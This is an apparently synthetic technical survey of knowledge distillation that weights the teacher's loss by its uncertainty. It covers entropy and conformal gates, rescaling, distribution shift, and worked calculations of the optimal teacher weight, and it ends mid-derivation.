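# Reducing a student model's reliance on an uncertain teacher, and whether it helps under distribution shift

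## Teacher, student, uncertainty and distribution shift

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The usual aim is to compress a large, accurate model that costs too much to run into a small one that behaves like it. Imitation learning applies the same idea to behaviour. The teacher may be a person or a control policy (a rule that maps each situation to an action), and the student learns to choose the same actions. In both cases the student picks up the teacher's mistakes along with its skill, and teachers tend to make more mistakes on inputs unlike their training data. One remedy is for the student to rely less on the teacher where the teacher is uncertain. Whether that helps depends on how well the teacher's uncertainty predicts its mistakes, and on what else the student can learn from.

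### The combined loss

A model learns by adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. Most of the methods at issue here minimise some version of

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,L_{\text{task}}(x;\theta)+\lambda\,w(x)\,L_{\text{teacher}}(x;\theta)\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is one training example, such as an image, a prompt, a position in a text or a robot's situation. The task loss compares the student's output with something other than the teacher, such as a true label or a reward. The teacher loss measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall balance between the two losses, and the gate $w(x)$ lowers the teacher's weight on some examples and leaves it unchanged on others. In ordinary distillation, $w(x)=1$ for every example.

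When the gate closes on an example, the student can learn only from any task loss that remains. If that loss uses a true label, the student still learns from the example, and probably learns something better than it would from the uncertain teacher. If there is no task loss, the example drops out of training. The same gate can therefore have quite different effects in two experiments, depending on whether they include a task loss with true labels.

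The method's name and this two-part form come from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They took a weighted average of two losses, one against the teacher's probabilities and one against the correct labels, and generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels. For language models, Tavor, Ebenspanger and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation*, write the loss at each token (a word or piece of a word) as $\lambda$ times the teacher term plus $1-\lambda$ times the loss on the token that actually comes next in the training text. Although this formula includes a label term, they set $\lambda=1$ in their experiments, so the actual next token plays no part in the loss.

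Why train on the teacher's probabilities at all, rather than on its top answer? A hard label names one class and treats every other class as equally wrong. A soft label is the full list of probabilities, and the small ones carry information. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of passing for a carrot. Because such probabilities are often too small to affect training, the three authors soften them with a temperature $T$. A network produces a raw score $z_i$ for each class, and the softened probability is

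$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A higher $T$ flattens the distribution. It also scales the gradients from the teacher term by $1/T^2$, so that term is multiplied by $T^2$ to compensate. Without this correction, changing the temperature would also change the teacher's weight.

One of their experiments on handwritten digits shows how much information the small probabilities can carry. They removed every 3 from the student's training examples, so the student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher gave that class on other digits. After they adjusted the student's overall tendency to answer "3", it classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly.

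Discounting an uncertain teacher can discard useful information. Hinton and colleagues point out that soft labels with high entropy (a spread-out distribution, defined below) provide much more information per example than hard labels do. *Extracurricular Learning* (2020) trained students only on held-out examples that the teacher had misclassified, and the students still reached surprisingly high accuracy from the teacher's soft labels. The rest of the teacher's distribution was therefore useful even though its top answer was always wrong. But the examples came from the same dataset as the teacher's training data, so the result does not settle how useful soft labels are on unfamiliar data.

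### Entropy, calibration and KL divergence

The commonest stand-in for a teacher's uncertainty is the Shannon entropy of its output distribution $p$,

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. Two equally likely answers give $\log 2$, about 0.69 in natural-log units.

Entropy can also be read as a predictor's estimate of its own loss, which matters more here. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) explains that entropy equals the average log loss a predictor would incur if its own probabilities were correct. This may differ from the predictor's actual loss.

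A teacher's confidence is trustworthy, at least on average, if the teacher is calibrated. A calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability, and likewise at other levels of confidence. Researchers often measure miscalibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Calibration depends on the data, so a teacher that is calibrated on one distribution can be miscalibrated on another. Calibration also doesn't require confidence to vary between questions. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors.

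In practice, teachers are often overconfident. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, argue that conventional training tends to collapse a teacher's probabilities into sharp peaks, and that rescaling them afterwards with a temperature cannot restore distinctions the teacher never represented. Wrong answers with high probability are the worst case for a gate, because the student still learns from them at full weight. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents such errors in language models, including on questions the models can otherwise answer correctly.

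The teacher loss itself is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions. With $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student,

$$\text{forward: }\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},\qquad \text{reverse: }\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's distribution, so it penalizes a student for giving little probability to any output that is likely under the teacher. (It differs from the cross-entropy that Hinton and colleagues used only by the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student.) Reverse KL averages over the student's distribution. It penalizes the student for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher, but adds little penalty when the student leaves out some of the likely ones.

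The direction of the KL divergence can change which student scores better. Suppose the teacher gives two good answers 49.5% each and a bad one 1%. One student concentrates on a single good answer, with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, while another spreads its probability evenly over all three. Forward KL is lower for the even student (0.36 versus 1.59), even though that student puts a third of its probability on the bad answer. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated student (0.63 versus 0.91). There is much less room for this disagreement when the teacher is confident, because covering the teacher's options is then nearly the same as picking the best of them. The choice of direction therefore matters most when the teacher is uncertain, which is also when a gate would act.

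All of this assumes access to the teacher's probabilities. A common shortcut with language models is to train the student on one sampled answer per prompt. Cui and Pei (2026) note in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that this collapses the teacher's distribution to a single point and discards its uncertainty. A gate then needs another way to estimate that uncertainty, such as sampling several answers to the same prompt.

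### Ambiguity and ignorance

A high-entropy output can mean two things. One is ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, where a request has several acceptable answers and the model spreads its probability over them. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) includes the request to name an animal that lives in the desert. A model that assigns half its probability to "camel" and half to "scorpion" has an entropy of 0.69, but nothing is wrong with it.

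*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses Marie Curie's country of birth as an example of a question with a single right answer. A model that splits its probability evenly between Poland and France also has an entropy of 0.69, but here the spread reflects ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. More training data typically reduces this kind of uncertainty, whereas no amount of data will change the fact that more than one animal lives in the desert.

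Entropy alone cannot distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. In a controlled classification experiment in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026), entropy reached the same maximum at one point where the uncertainty was almost all ambiguity and at another where it was all ignorance. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) makes the same criticism of a language model's next-token entropy.

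The standard way to pull them apart uses several models in place of one. Train two copies of the teacher separately. On the desert question both copies might give camel and scorpion half each; on the Curie question one might give Poland nearly all the probability and the other France. The averaged prediction is an even split in both cases, with the same entropy. But the copies agree with each other about the desert and disagree about Curie. In symbols,

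$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\tfrac1M\sum_m H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{ambiguity}}+\underbrace{\text{disagreement among the } M \text{ copies}}_{\text{ignorance}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the copies' predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that these quantities are only estimates of what their labels promise, sometimes very inaccurate ones, and that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different things at once. Copies trained on the same data can also share a mistake, and then there is no disagreement to measure.

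Discounting the teacher makes sense when its uncertainty comes from ignorance, but when the question is ambiguous, the student should learn the spread of the teacher's predictions. A gate that removes this spread can leave the student with too little variety. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, regard high-entropy tokens in mathematical reasoning largely as points where several continuations are valid, and they strengthen the teacher's term there. So it isn't obvious whether a gate should weaken or strengthen the teacher's term when the teacher is uncertain.

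### Where distribution shift enters

"Distillation under distribution shift" can refer to at least three situations, and a gate has a different job in each.

One kind of shift is a gap between the teacher's training data and the student's. For example, a hospital might use a model trained on one type of scanner to label images from another. This shift makes the training targets themselves worse. Uncertainty weighting seems well suited to this case, because the teacher's epistemic uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar inputs, spreading out its output and reducing the student's reliance on it. But the output may not spread out, since a network can give a sharp answer on inputs far from anything it was trained on. Bickford Smith and colleagues list the idea that epistemic uncertainty rises predictably with distance from the training data among the misleading implications of the popular view.

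Another problem is a gap between the student's training data and the data it meets in use. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) studies this case and assumes a teacher that performs well on both. In experiments that left whole groups of examples out of training, the student still agreed with the teacher on the remaining groups but agreed less on the missing ones. The teacher's targets were good, but the student had too few of them where it needed them. Discounting the teacher seems unlikely to help with that, and it could make the gap worse if the teacher's uncertain examples happen to resemble the missing groups.

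The remaining gap is between what the teacher would write or do and what the student writes or does. A language model predicts each token from the prefix, the text already written. If the student trains on text the teacher wrote, it sees only the teacher's prefixes in training, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Imitation learning has the same problem. Recordings of a careful driver contain few examples of how to get back from the edge of the road. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. This closes the gap for the student, but the teacher now has to judge continuations of text it would never have written. This mismatch can arise without any change in the dataset, and it shifts during training as the student changes.

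These gaps can occur together, and a test score alone will not say which of them did the damage.

### What a gated student has to beat

If a gated student outscores one trained with full teacher weight, we have a practical reason to use the gate but know little about why it helped. The gate lowers the total teacher weight, makes the weights uneven, and ties them to uncertainty. Any of these changes could be responsible for the improvement.

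Comparing the gated student with one trained using a smaller constant teacher weight, set to the gate's average, shows whether the gate helps by reducing the teacher's influence overall or by reducing it where the teacher is uncertain. If the constant-weight student does as well, the teacher was simply too influential and measuring uncertainty was unnecessary. This comparison works best when there is a task loss, because lowering the teacher's weight then gives the labels or the reward more influence. With no task loss, multiplying the whole loss by a constant mostly changes the size of the training steps, and many common optimisers largely cancel even that. The constant also needs as much tuning as the gate, since a well-tuned gate will often beat a carelessly chosen constant.

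Shuffling the gate's weights among the examples is a sharper test, because it keeps their average and spread and removes only their link to uncertainty. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a control of this kind, although its weights follow the student's probability for each token, not the teacher's uncertainty. On a set of mathematics problems, the unweighted student averaged 66.55%, the weighted one 69.20%, and the one with shuffled weights 67.95%. Shuffling kept about half of the gain. Without this control, a reader would have credited the whole gain to matching the weights to the right tokens. The results come from one random seed, and the differences are small.

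The last comparison is with a student that has no teacher. Depending on what other supervision is available, this student is trained on the true labels alone, trained on the reward alone, or, if the teacher is the only source of supervision, left as it was before distillation. This comparison shows whether using the teacher helped at all. If a teacher does harm on unfamiliar data, a gate that excludes it almost completely will easily beat giving it full weight, but may still do no better than ignoring the teacher from the start.

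A claim about distribution shift requires testing all of these students both on data like the teacher's own and on data unlike it. A gate that helps equally on both may be worth using, but its benefit has little to do with shift.

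## How a student's loss is made to depend on the teacher's uncertainty

A gate converts an estimate of the teacher's uncertainty into a weight on the teacher's term in the loss. Its designer has to choose the estimate, the conversion formula, the unit to weight (such as a whole example or a single token), and what the student learns from when the weight is low. Two early methods differ greatly in these choices.

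### Two early methods

Dehghani, Mehrjou and colleagues (2017), in *Fidelity-Weighted Learning*, had many examples with cheap, unreliable labels and a few with true ones. They trained the student on the cheap labels first. Then they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction, to the few true labels. Its input was the student's internal representation, the numbers that the student's earlier layers compute from an example. The Gaussian process then served as the teacher. It relabelled all the data, and the student trained again on the new labels, while a factor of

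$$\exp(-\beta\,\Sigma(x))$$

scaled the size of each training step. Here $\Sigma(x)$ is the teacher's uncertainty about example $x$, and $\beta$ sets how fast the weight falls as uncertainty grows. Where the teacher was unsure, the student hardly moved, so it kept what it had learned from the cheap labels.

In one test, the student learned to rank documents for search queries. A keyword-matching formula supplied weak labels, and only about 250 queries had true relevance judgements. On the Robust04 collection, a student trained on the weak labels and then on the true ones scored 0.281 in mean average precision, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Using the Gaussian process's labels raised the score to 0.298 without weights and 0.312 with them, so a little under half of the gain came from the weighting. But the weighted student also took smaller steps on average. Dehghani and colleagues tried a constant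 weight equal to the average weight only on the weak labels, so the smaller steps may explain part of the difference.

In *Hard Gate Knowledge Distillation*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2022) trained a translation model at each token on either the teacher's distribution or the true next token from the training text, instead of blending the two. Their gate compared the probability the student gave the true token with the probability a calibrated teacher gave it. If the student's probability was higher, they treated the student as overconfident and trained it only on the teacher's distribution. Otherwise they trained it only on the true token.

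This gate can do the opposite of an ordinary uncertainty gate. Suppose the student gives the true token 50%. If the teacher gives it 90%, the student learns from the label, but if the teacher gives it only 40%, the student learns from the teacher. That makes sense when the teacher's doubt correctly reflects how unpredictable the token is, so the method needs a calibrated teacher. If the teacher put 90% on a wrong token, the student's whole loss would also come from the teacher. On one German-to-English dataset, the method raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 40.6 under ordinary training to 44.0, and cut expected calibration error from 15.0% to 2.9%. The teacher had the same architecture as the student, and the experiments did not test distribution shift.

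### Measuring the uncertainty

Entropy is the uncertainty measure that takes the least compute, because it needs only one run of the teacher. With natural logarithms, a confident output over three classes, (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), has an entropy of about 0.39. A more spread-out output, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), has an entropy of about 1.09, close to the maximum of $\log 3\approx1.10$.

Entropy also depends on the temperature. *Uncertainty-Aware Dual-Student Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Image Classification* (Gore, Dey and Mishra, 2025) computes it from the teacher's ordinary probabilities, although it distils at a temperature of 4. At that temperature, the confident output softens to roughly (0.51, 0.25, 0.25), with an entropy of 1.03. A gate that used the softened probabilities would treat a 90% answer as almost a pure guess.

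If the teacher consists of several networks, their disagreement offers another measure. *DEED*, a method for distilling such ensembles, comes with four options:

- the entropy of the average prediction, divided by its maximum;
- mutual information, the usual name for the disagreement term that stands for ignorance;
- vote entropy, the entropy of the networks' top answers;
- the variance of their raw scores.

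Vote entropy and mutual information can differ sharply. Suppose two networks give two classes probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51). Their votes split evenly, so vote entropy is at its maximum, but mutual information is only about 0.0002 because the two predictions are nearly identical. Vote entropy is more useful when each network is confident. *DEED* uses its measure to weight additional loss terms and leaves the distillation loss at full weight, so it is more relevant here for its measures than as an example of a gate.

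For numerical forecasts, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust, How to Distill*, make the same split with variances. With two teachers whose weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ sum to one, the variance of the combined forecast is

$$w_1\sigma_1^2+w_2\sigma_2^2+w_1w_2(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2.$$

If two teachers predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1 and a weight of one half, their own variances contribute 1 to the total variance and their disagreement contributes 4. Without the disagreement term, the combined prediction of 12 would have a variance of only 1, even though neither teacher predicted 12. Disagreement helps measure uncertainty only if the teachers make different errors. Dey and colleagues found a correlation of 0.998 between the errors of two of their forecasting models, Chronos and Moirai, on weather data, so comparing those two would reveal almost nothing about when they are wrong.

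Entropy and disagreement both come from the teachers' outputs, so they miss a confident error that all the teachers share. A correctness predictor might catch it. This is a small model trained on labelled examples to predict, from the teacher's internal activations, whether the teacher's answer is right. The predicted probability can then serve as the weight. Fidelity-weighted learning did something similar earlier, fitting a Gaussian process to true labels, but it used the student's internal representation. Dey and colleagues also train a predictor on the teachers' actual errors, but they give it simple features such as recent volatility so that people can inspect its decisions. Any such predictor needs labels, and it may fail on data unlike its training data.

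### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the teacher's single answer with a set of labels, and the size of the set can measure the teacher's uncertainty.

1. Take $n$ labelled examples that the teacher did not train on. Give each a score that is high when the teacher does badly, such as $s_i=1-p(\text{true label})$.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and call the one at rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ the quantile $q$.
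3. For a new input, keep every label whose score would be at most $q$. With the score above, these are the labels with a probability of at least $1-q$.
4. Count the labels in the set and give the teacher less weight when there are more of them.

With 19 labelled examples and $\alpha=0.1$, the rank is 18. If the 18th-lowest score is 0.72, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.28. The set then has one label for the confident output and three for the spread output.

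The set contains the true label with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, so it will usually fall at or below $q$. More precisely, the examples must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them does not change their joint distribution. With too few examples, the guarantee is uninformative. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) sets the quantile to infinity when $\alpha<1/(n+1)$, and the set then contains every label. A useful 95% guarantee therefore requires at least 19 labelled examples.

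By the same argument, if the teacher does worse on new data after a distribution shift, the scores there are higher than the old calibration scores. The old quantile is then too low, and the sets contain the true label less often than intended. Fresh calibration examples fix this, but step 1 needs their true labels. *AUKT* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which weights a teacher by the size of its conformal sets, therefore takes calibration data from the student's domain. Its image experiments split 50,000 labelled training images, some with added noise, into 45,000 for the student and 5,000 for calibration. The method thus needs labels from the new domain, and it uses some for calibration that the student could have trained on.

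Stronger assumptions can reduce the number of new labels needed. Under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not, one can give more weight to old calibration examples that resemble the new data. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, warn that estimates of these weights become unstable when the old and new inputs overlap little, which is probably when the student should rely on the teacher least. Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, study the harder case in which the relation between inputs and labels also changes.

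Even valid coverage holds only on average. Pathak and Seifi (2026), in *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation*, got 90% coverage overall but only about 60% on the hardest quarter of video frames. A gate based on set size also needs the sets to grow where the teacher is unreliable. In one comparison on clean and corrupted images in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), standard sets covered the true label 90% of the time overall but only 49% in one group. The sets in that group averaged 1.44 labels, against 1.28 overall, so the gate would hardly have treated that group differently.

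Calibration sets a single number, $q$, for all inputs, and only the teacher's own probabilities distinguish one input from another. If the teacher gives a wrong label 90% probability, the set will usually contain only that label and the gate will stay open. Many such errors in the calibration data would raise $q$ and enlarge the sets for all inputs, including those the teacher classifies correctly. Conformal sets therefore do not fix confident errors, although Liu and colleagues present them as more rigorous than entropy.

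Set size can also change sharply with $q$. In the example above, the spread output gets three labels when $q$ is 0.72, one when it is 0.65, and none when it is 0.5, because no label then reaches the required 50%. An implementation has to treat an empty set as uncertain or force at least one label into it. Small changes to the input can also affect set size. According to *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025), flipping ImageNet photographs left to right changes the set size for 75% of them at 99% coverage.

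Regression has a worse problem. The usual score there is the absolute residual $|y-f(x)|$, the distance between the true value and the prediction. The result is an interval around each prediction, which *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) writes in the standard way as

$$[\,f(x)-q,\;f(x)+q\,].$$

The interval's length is $2q$ for every input. Yet the steering experiment in *AUKT*, as Liu and colleagues describe it, uses this score and gives the teacher a weight of 1 if the interval is shorter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. This rule therefore uses the teacher for the whole dataset or not at all. A common remedy is to divide each residual by an estimate $\hat\sigma(x)$ of how hard the input is. The length then becomes $2q\,\hat\sigma(x)$, which varies between inputs only because $\hat\sigma(x)$ does.

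### The shape of the gate

Once there is a measure of uncertainty, a formula has to turn it into a weight. A hard threshold keeps the teacher's term below some level of entropy and drops it above. The linear gate that Gore and colleagues use is $w=1-H/\log C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The exponential gate is $w=\exp(-\beta H)$. On the two example outputs they give:

| Gate | Confident output, $H\approx0.39$ | Spread output, $H\approx1.09$ |
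|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold at $H=0.5$ | 1 | 0 |
| Linear | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Exponential, $\beta=1$ | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Exponential, $\beta=3$ | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Exponential, $\beta=1$, rescaled to average 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The linear gate almost removes the spread output, while the exponential gate with $\beta=1$ gives it half the weight of the confident one. But how much the linear gate reduces a weight depends on the number of classes. Adding 97 classes with practically no probability raises $\log C$ to 4.6, and the same two outputs then get weights of 0.91 and 0.76. With a language model's vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the weights are 0.97 and 0.91, so the gate has very little effect. The exponential gate gives the same weights in all three cases.

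Conformal gates also range from all-or-nothing to gradual. The first version of *AUKT* used the teacher only when the conformal prediction set contained exactly one label. In the later version, renamed *Adaptive Conformal Guidance for Learning under Uncertainty* (2025), Liu and colleagues rescale the set size $|\mathcal C|$ to $u=(|\mathcal C|-1)/(K-1)$ for $K$ classes and use the weight $w=\exp(-10u)$ for distillation. With 100 classes, a set of two labels gets a weight of 0.90 and a set of ten gets 0.40, whereas the original rule would have given both zero.

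Raising the temperature $T$ on uncertain examples also reduces the teacher's weight there, provided the loss omits the usual $T^2$ correction. Dey and colleagues apply this idea to forecasting, where there are no class probabilities to soften. They instead divide the squared distance between student and teacher by about $\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is their temperature, so a temperature of 10 leaves about 1% of the weight.

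A small network sets this temperature from the teachers' uncertainties. On data about carbon exchange over cropland, it produced values above 6,000, which effectively removes the teachers' influence. Dey and colleagues liken this to a circuit breaker. However, they train the network on the same total loss that it scales, and nothing in that loss limits the temperature. The network can therefore always lower the loss by raising $\tau$, whether or not the teacher is wrong, so the high values are weak evidence that it had detected bad teaching. In *Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Sun, Han and colleagues also avoid a fixed gate formula, but they use a Bayesian model to infer the balance between data and teacher.

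### Rescaled weights

The two exponential weights in the example average about 0.51, so the gate roughly halves the teacher's total weight. Dividing each weight by this average gives 1.33 and 0.67, which add up to 2, the same total as with no gate. Rescaling therefore moves weight from the spread output to the confident one without reducing the teacher's total weight.

*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rescales in this way to keep the size of the loss steady. It weights each token by $\exp(-\beta H)$, with $\beta=1$ by default, and divides by the average weight over all the tokens that receive the teacher term. This helps in experiments because a rescaled gate can't do better merely by lowering the teacher's average weight.

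Dividing the weights by their average has a drawback under distribution shift. Suppose unfamiliar data raises the teacher's entropy by the same amount $\delta$ on every token. Each exponential weight and the average shrink by the same factor, $e^{-\beta\delta}$, which cancels in the division, so the teacher loses no influence despite being more uncertain on every token. A rescaled gate responds only to differences within the group it averages over, so it protects the student poorly when the teacher is unreliable on all of the data.

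Rescaling the uncertainties themselves can also hide an overall change in them. *SLaM* (2023) applies the formula from fidelity-weighted learning to distillation on unlabelled examples, but first divides each example's uncertainty by the total over the dataset. Doubling the teacher's uncertainty on every example would therefore leave all the weights unchanged.

### What receives the weight

In image classification, each example usually gets one weight. In text, weights can be set for units such as single tokens or whole answers, and the choice can change how much the gate reduces the weight on uncertain tokens. For example, in an answer of 100 tokens, the teacher might have an entropy of 0.05 on 95 tokens and 1.5 on the other five. An exponential gate with $\beta=1$ gives the five uncertain tokens a weight of 0.22. If the gate instead uses the average entropy of the whole answer, which is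 0.12, every token gets 0.88. Averaging can therefore hide the teacher's uncertainty about a few decisive words. But per-token weights can't respond to a problem with the whole answer, such as a wrong method that the teacher continues with confidence.

Instead of averaging over a sequence, Lee and colleagues also tested a gate for whole sentences that compares the product of the student's token probabilities with the product of the teacher's. One badly predicted token can change a product a great deal, so this gate is sensitive to rare tokens that would have little effect on an average. Another option is to weight a whole prompt by how much several sampled answers agree.

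When there are several teachers, each can get its own weight. Dey and colleagues train a router, a small network that divides the weight between teachers for each stretch of data. During training, the target weight for one of two teachers is the other's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors. If the squared errors are 1 and 3, the better teacher's target weight is 0.75. Because the weights always sum to one, the router can shift influence to a better teacher but can't reduce the teachers' combined influence when both are bad. The method uses the temperature to reduce it in that case.

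### What remains where the weight is low

For a single numerical prediction with squared errors, Liu and colleagues work out where the student ends up. With a true value $y$, a teacher's prediction $t$, and constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on the two losses, the best prediction is

$$f=\frac{\lambda_1 y+w\lambda_2 t}{\lambda_1+w\lambda_2}.$$

If the true value is 10, the teacher predicts 16, and both constants are 1, lowering the weight $w$ moves the student's prediction towards the true value. The prediction is 13 with $w=1$, about 11.5 with $w=0.34$, and 10 with $w=0$.

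Without the label ($\lambda_1=0$), the weight cancels, and the student's best prediction is 16 for every $w$ above zero. A low weight then makes the student learn this example more slowly but doesn't give it a better target. The gate can still matter because all the examples share the student's parameters, and the heavily weighted ones have more influence when they conflict. But a student with enough capacity and training time to fit every example would still copy the teacher's doubtful answers unless their weight were exactly zero. With zero weight, the student's answer depends on how it generalises from the other examples.

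So what the student falls back on when the teacher is discounted deserves as much attention as the weighting formula. In the method of Gore and colleagues, the true label keeps its full weight on every example. In the semi-supervised experiments of Liu and colleagues, the targets for unlabelled images are the model's own earlier guesses, and nothing replaces a guess that the gate discounts. Fidelity-weighted learning falls in between, because its small steps keep the student close to its previous prediction, which is a sensible fallback only if the weak labels behind that prediction were reasonably accurate.

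Even when training includes a reward, the student may get no signal from it at tokens where the teacher is uncertain. Li and colleagues train a language model on problems with checkable answers, and the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a correct solution. They apply a reward loss to correct answers and only the weighted teacher loss to incorrect answers for which that extra information exists. At an uncertain token in one of those incorrect answers, the student therefore gets a weak signal from the teacher and none from the reward.

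## What mathematical analysis says about weighting a fallible teacher

If we knew how large a teacher's errors were, we could calculate how much weight to give the teacher. For a single numerical target, the calculation takes a few lines and shows what a gate would have to measure.

### The best weight for one example

Suppose the student's target blends a label with the teacher's prediction, with a share $a$ for the teacher and $1-a$ for the label. The label is right on average but noisy, with error variance $s$. The teacher has mean squared error $m$, and the two errors are independent. The blend then has an expected squared error of

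$$(1-a)^2 s+a^2 m.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives the best share and the error that remains:

$$a^*=\frac{s}{s+m},\qquad \text{error}=\frac{sm}{s+m}.$$

Suppose $s=1$. A good teacher with $m=0.25$ should get a share of 0.8, which gives the blend an error of 0.2, lower than that of either source alone. If a shift in the data raises $m$ to 4, the best share falls to 0.2 and the error rises to 0.8. Keeping the share at 0.8 would give an error of 2.6, much worse than the error of 1 from the label alone.

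Even when the teacher's squared error is four times the label's ($m=4$), the teacher's best share isn't zero, and the blend's squared error is 20% lower than the label's alone. This is the simplest reason why a weak or noisy teacher can help, and why closing a gate completely can discard useful information. The result assumes that the two errors are independent. If they have covariance $c$, the best share becomes $(s-c)/(s+m-2c)$. With $s=1$ and $m=4$, a correlation of 0.5 makes $c=1$ and the best share zero. A teacher that learned from labels with the same systematic mistakes could easily have errors this correlated with the label's.

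In practice a dataset mixes examples on which the teacher is good with examples on which it is poor. Suppose half have $m=0.25$ and half have $m=4$, again with $s=1$. Different ways of choosing the teacher's share give these average errors:

| Teacher's share | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (label alone) | 1.00 |
| 0.32 everywhere, the best constant | 0.68 |
| 0.8 where the teacher is good, 0.2 where it is poor | 0.50 |
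| 0.8 and 0.2, shuffled among the examples | 1.06 |
| 0.8 where the teacher is poor, 0.2 where it is good | 1.63 |

The ideal gate improves on a well-tuned constant by 0.18. But the same weights do slightly worse than no teacher when they are unrelated to the teacher's errors, and far worse when they favor the teacher where its errors are larger. Weighting by uncertainty therefore helps only to the extent that the uncertainty predicts the teacher's errors, which has to be measured.

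Liu and colleagues leave out this link in their theoretical argument for the conformal gate. They use the gradient of the combined loss to show that a weight near zero suppresses the teacher's part. Then they solve for the student's best prediction, the weighted average of label and teacher from the previous section, and note that it approaches the label as the weight falls. Both steps are correct, but they would also hold for a weight drawn at random. They show that the gate keeps the student from learning the teacher's mistakes only if the weight is low where the teacher is wrong. Liu and colleagues assume this by treating noisy predictions and uncertain predictions as the same thing. The conformal guarantee doesn't justify this assumption, because it concerns coverage averaged over all inputs.

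Another problem with their argument is that it would justify training without a teacher. It assumes the label is correct, so moving towards the label is always an improvement. The best weight for the teacher would then be zero on every example where the teacher differs from the label at all, however confident the teacher was.

### Why a teacher can help when the labels are correct

With noise-free labels ($s=0$), the formula for the best share gives the teacher no weight, however good it is. Yet distillation often helps students that also have correct labels. The formula doesn't capture this benefit because it treats each target separately, whereas a real student has to generalise from limited examples with an imperfect training procedure. The benefit must therefore come from finite data, optimisation, or regularisation (anything that discourages the student from fitting quirks of its training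 examples).

In classification, even a correct label can be a noisy target. Suppose 70% of the blurry pictures of a certain kind show cats. Each picture's correct label is either 1 or 0, but the best prediction for all of them is 0.7. A student with unlimited data would learn to predict 0.7 without a teacher, by averaging the labels. A student with little data may do better with a teacher whose output is already close to 0.7.

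Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, work out how close is close enough. They analyse stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, which updates a model from a few randomly chosen examples at a time. Their teacher outputs the true class probabilities plus random noise with mean zero and variance $\nu$. After $t$ steps of size $\alpha$, the student's expected squared distance from the best parameters is at most

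$$(1-\alpha\mu)^t D_0+\frac{2\alpha}{\mu}\,G,$$

where $D_0$ is the squared distance at the start and $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. Training shrinks the first term towards zero. The second term is a floor, because individual examples keep pulling the student in different directions even at the optimum. $G$ is the average squared size of those pulls. For hard labels and for the noisy teacher, it is

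$$G_{\text{label}}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_k\frac{\|J_k\|^2}{p_k},\qquad G_{\text{teacher}}=\nu\;\mathbb{E}_x\sum_k\frac{\|J_k\|^2}{p_k^2}.$$

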